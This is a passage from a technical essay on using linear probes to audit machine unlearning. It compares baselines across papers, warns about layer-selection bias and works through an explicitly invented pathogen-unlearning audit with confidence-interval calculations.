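SSD needed between 20% and 48% fewer epochs than the retrained models, depending on the runs compared. The true gap is probably larger, because three retrained models never reached 90% and so are missing from the range of 44 to 48 epochs. Three runs per method is a small sample, but the ranges don't overlap. SCRUB's four or five epochs mean little, because it scored 0% on the retained classes, as would a network that labels every picture an airplane.

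The Amnesiac results are harder to explain. The probe detected the forgotten class better there than on SSD, yet none of the three Amnesiac runs relearned it within the allowed number of epochs. The performance of a probe trained on 5,000 labelled airplanes is evidently a poor guide to whether a network can relearn the class from five.

### Why two retrained baselines differ by 32 points

Gao and colleagues ran what looks like the same experiment, but their retrained baseline was 77.4%. Four differences might explain the gap.

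Yong and colleagues unlearned one class, while Gao and colleagues averaged over all ten. Some classes are easier to read than others, but the standard deviation across Gao and colleagues' ten results was only 4.6 points. Ten numbers with that spread must all lie within about 14 points of their average, so none of the ten classes scored below 63%, and the choice of class can't produce 45% by itself.

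Gao and colleagues scored the probe on test pictures, while Yong and colleagues appear to have scored it on the forget set, which the probe had trained on. This should raise Yong and colleagues' baseline, which makes the puzzle harder to explain. But it helps explain why their original model scored 98.2% and Gao and colleagues' scored only 94.0%.

Gao and colleagues trained from scratch, while Yong and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 networks from weights trained for 30 epochs on CIFAR-100, which has no airplane class. The extra classes should give a network more general features, so if they change the baseline, they probably raise it too.

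Yong and colleagues trained their probe for ten epochs at a small learning rate (0.001). That may be enough for a new classifier to find the tight clusters of the retained classes, but not to separate airplanes, which overlap with other classes. If Gao and colleagues trained their probe for longer, it would have separated airplanes better.

The probe's training is the most likely explanation, though neither team has tested it. Gao and colleagues' probe scored about four points lower on the retained classes than the network's own output, as would happen if its boundaries had shifted to include the forgotten class. Yong and colleagues' probe scored only half a point lower. Jeon and colleagues' lightly trained probe also gave a low retrained baseline, of at most 41%. Running Gao and colleagues' probe on Yong and colleagues' networks, or the reverse, would show whether the training is responsible.

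An auditor can't take a baseline from another paper, even one that uses the same architecture and dataset. Comparisons within a paper are more likely to hold across papers. The share of the gap remaining after SCRUB was 0.02 in Yong and colleagues' results and −0.15 in Gao and colleagues'. Both teams therefore found that SCRUB came close to the retrained model, although their retrained models were 32 points apart.

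### Reporting the best of many layers

An auditor who fits a probe at every layer and reports the highest score will overstate how much the probe can read. Suppose a 32-layer model has no information about the answers, so the probe at every layer is guessing. On 600 four-option questions, each score has a standard error of 1.8 points. If the 32 scores were independent, the highest would average about 2.07 standard errors above the mean, or 28.7% instead of 25%. On 100 questions it would average 34%. Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so their scores are correlated, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

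The bias is worse if the auditor picks the layer where the unlearned model beats the never-trained one by the most. On 600 questions, the difference between two scores between 40% and 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 points. With 32 independent layers, the unlearned model's largest lead would then be roughly 6 points even if the two models were equally good.

One remedy is to choose the layer on questions that don't count towards the final score, as *LUMOS* does with its development set. The same rule applies to every other setting the auditor tunes. *Represented but misread* (2026), which probes language models for information about a text's authorship, chose the probe's regularisation strength by a further cross-validation inside the training data. However, it fitted two preparatory steps, which rescale and rotate the activations, on all of the training data, including the parts that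 this inner cross-validation held out. Removing that leak changed the probe's separation score (in standard deviations) by only −0.03 on average, so this shortcut mattered little, but choosing the layer on the test questions is a much bigger one.

Another remedy is to fix the layer before looking at any scores. *Represented but misread* reports probes at every layer but compares models at two thirds of the network's depth, which works even for models with different numbers of layers. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) probes several training checkpoints of one model, all at layer 24. In an audit, the original, unlearned and never-trained models usually share an architecture, so the same layer number refers to the same depth in each.

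A probe fixed to one layer can miss differences that appear in another. In Yong and colleagues' networks, the original model's activations closely resembled a retrained model's (similarity about 0.9) in the first three of four blocks and differed clearly only in the last. An auditor can use questions set aside for this purpose to find the layer where the probe best separates the original model from the never-trained model, then probe the unlearned model at that layer. But this misses knowledge that the unlearning method has moved to other layers, so it's still worth publishing the scores for all layers next to the main result.

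If the auditor wants to report the best layer, the control has to go through the same layer selection, as Rupa and Andy's shuffled labels did.

### A worked audit

The following audit and its numbers are invented. A developer has used an unlearning method to remove knowledge about pathogens from a language model. The auditor has a benchmark of four-option questions and a never-trained model, meaning one pretrained with the original recipe on text that doesn't cover pathogens. The auditor fits the same kind of regularised linear probe to each model, uses the training questions to choose the layer, and scores the probe on 600 held-out questions.

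| What the classifier reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unlearned model's activations, shuffled training labels | 26% |
| Question and options only, no activations | 33% |
| Never-trained model's activations | 41% |
| Unlearned model's activations | 46% |
| Original model's activations | 68% |

The probe trained on shuffled labels gets 156 answers correct, compared with 150 expected from guessing, a difference well within chance. This suggests that no test answers leaked into the training and that no letter is much more common than the rest. It doesn't show whether the probe can learn the task from real labels.

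The question-only baseline scores 8 points above chance, so some answers can be guessed from the wording. The never-trained model adds another 8 points, which come from related biology and from what the probe can learn with a good representation of the text. The unlearned model scores 21 points above chance, and 16 of those points therefore require no knowledge from the forget set. The original model scores 27 points above the never-trained one, so the probe passes its positive control.

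How much did the unlearning method leave behind? Against chance and against the never-trained model, the share of the gap that remains is

$$\frac{46 - 25}{68 - 25} = \frac{21}{43} \approx 49\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{46 - 41}{68 - 41} = \frac{5}{27} \approx 19\%.$$

An auditor who used random guessing as the baseline would report that half of the knowledge remains. Using the never-trained model as the baseline lowers that estimate to about a fifth, which may be noise.

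#### How certain the five points are

If we treat the two scores as independent, the standard error of their difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.46 \cdot 0.54}{600} + \frac{0.41 \cdot 0.59}{600}} \approx 0.029,$$

or 2.9 points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors on either side of 5 points, which runs from about −0.6 to 10.6. The data are compatible with no leftover knowledge at all, and also with 10.6 points, which would be nearly 40% of the gap between the never-trained and original models. So the auditor can't conclude that the method failed, and can't conclude that it succeeded either.

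The two probes answered the same questions, and the auditor can use this. Many questions are easy or hard for both, and these contribute nothing to the difference. What matters is the questions that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 120 of them, of which 75 favour the unlearned model and 45 the never-trained one. The paired standard error is then

$$\frac{\sqrt{120 - 30^2/600}}{600} \approx 0.018,$$

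and the interval narrows to between 1.4 and 8.6 points. If the two probes' mistakes were unrelated, there would be nearly 300 such questions and pairing would gain nothing. An auditor should save the result for every question and not just the totals, because nobody can work out the paired interval from 46% and 41% alone.

The interval can also be too narrow. The calculations assume that the 600 questions are separate pieces of evidence, but benchmarks often ask several questions about the same topic. Let $m$ be the number of questions per topic and $\rho$ the correlation between results within a topic. The questions are then worth only

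$$\frac{600}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With six questions per topic and a correlation of 0.2, that is 300, and the unpaired interval widens to between −2.9 and 12.9. The auditor should also keep each topic on one side of the split. *Represented but misread* holds out whole groups of texts from the same source, and *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* groups its trials by passage.

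#### With 2,400 questions

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the standard error. With the same accuracies on 2,400 questions, the standard error is 1.4 points and the unpaired interval runs from 2.2 to 7.8 points, so the excess over this never-trained model is clearly above zero. About 1,540 questions would be enough to give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

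Few benchmarks are that large, and even WMDP has only 1,273 biology questions. Cross-validation helps because it scores every question once with a probe that wasn't trained on it. With all 1,273 questions scored, the interval would run from about 1.2 to 8.8, but the true uncertainty is somewhat larger because the folds share training data.

A method can pass an audit despite a clear excess. If the developer and the auditor agree to tolerate an excess of up to 10 points, the method passes on 2,400 questions, because the whole interval lies below 10. It doesn't pass on 600 questions, because the interval's upper end is 10.6. The two parties have to agree on the limit before anyone sees the scores, and the limit may have to be much stricter for a promise to delete personal records.

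More questions also won't remove noise that comes from the models. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* reports two runs of the unchanged QwQ on 300 school-maths questions. The runs differed only in how the computation was divided between processors, but their scores were 5.4 points apart. This noise should affect a probe less, because a probe reads activations rather than a long generated answer, and refitting the probe on several random splits is an easy way to check.

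#### With three never-trained models

Now suppose the auditor has three never-trained models with the same recipe but different random seeds, and the probe scores 38%, 41% and 44% on them.

| Never-trained model | Excess of the unlearned model | Share of the gap left |
|---|---|---|
| 38% | 8 points | 27% |
| 41% | 5 points | 19% |
| 44% | 2 points | 8% |

If only one of these models had been available, the audit would have found between 8% and 27%, depending on which one it was. The average is still 41%, but the auditor now asks whether a model that never saw the forget set could have scored 46%, rather than whether 46% differs from one particular model's 41%.

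If the scores of such models follow a normal distribution, the range in which one more of them would fall 95% of the time is

$$\bar{x} \pm t \, s \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{K}},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the $K$ reference scores, $s$ their standard deviation and $t$ a factor that allows for the small sample. Here $\bar{x}$ is 41, $s$ is 3 and $t$ is 4.30, which gives a range from 26% to 56%. The unlearned model's 46% is comfortably inside. A further never-trained model would land at least that far from the average of the first three more than a quarter of the time. The original model's 68% is well outside, so even this crude reference can tell the original and the unlearned model apart.

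The range is so wide mostly because three models give a poor estimate of how much such models vary. With ten reference models and the same average and spread, $t$ falls to 2.26 and the range is 34% to 48%. The unlearned model would still fall inside that range, but a model 8 points above the average would not. Training ten reference models is practical for invented facts such as TOFU's, but most auditors will never have even three models with filtered pretraining.

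A score of 41% on 600 questions has a standard error of 2 points, so part of the 3-point standard deviation among the three models is noise from the questions. Scoring the models on 2,400 questions would show how large their real differences are, but it would not shrink those differences.

From these numbers, the auditor can report that the probe recovers 22 points less from the unlearned model than from the original, and that the remaining excess is no larger than the differences between never-trained models. If the excess had been larger than those differences, the auditor would next test whether the model can use the information the probe recovers.

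All of this assumes that the three models differ only by chance. If the 38% comes from a model trained with a broad filter and the 44% from one trained with a narrow filter, averaging them makes no sense. The auditor then has to decide which filter matches the developer's promise and compare the unlearned model with that model alone.
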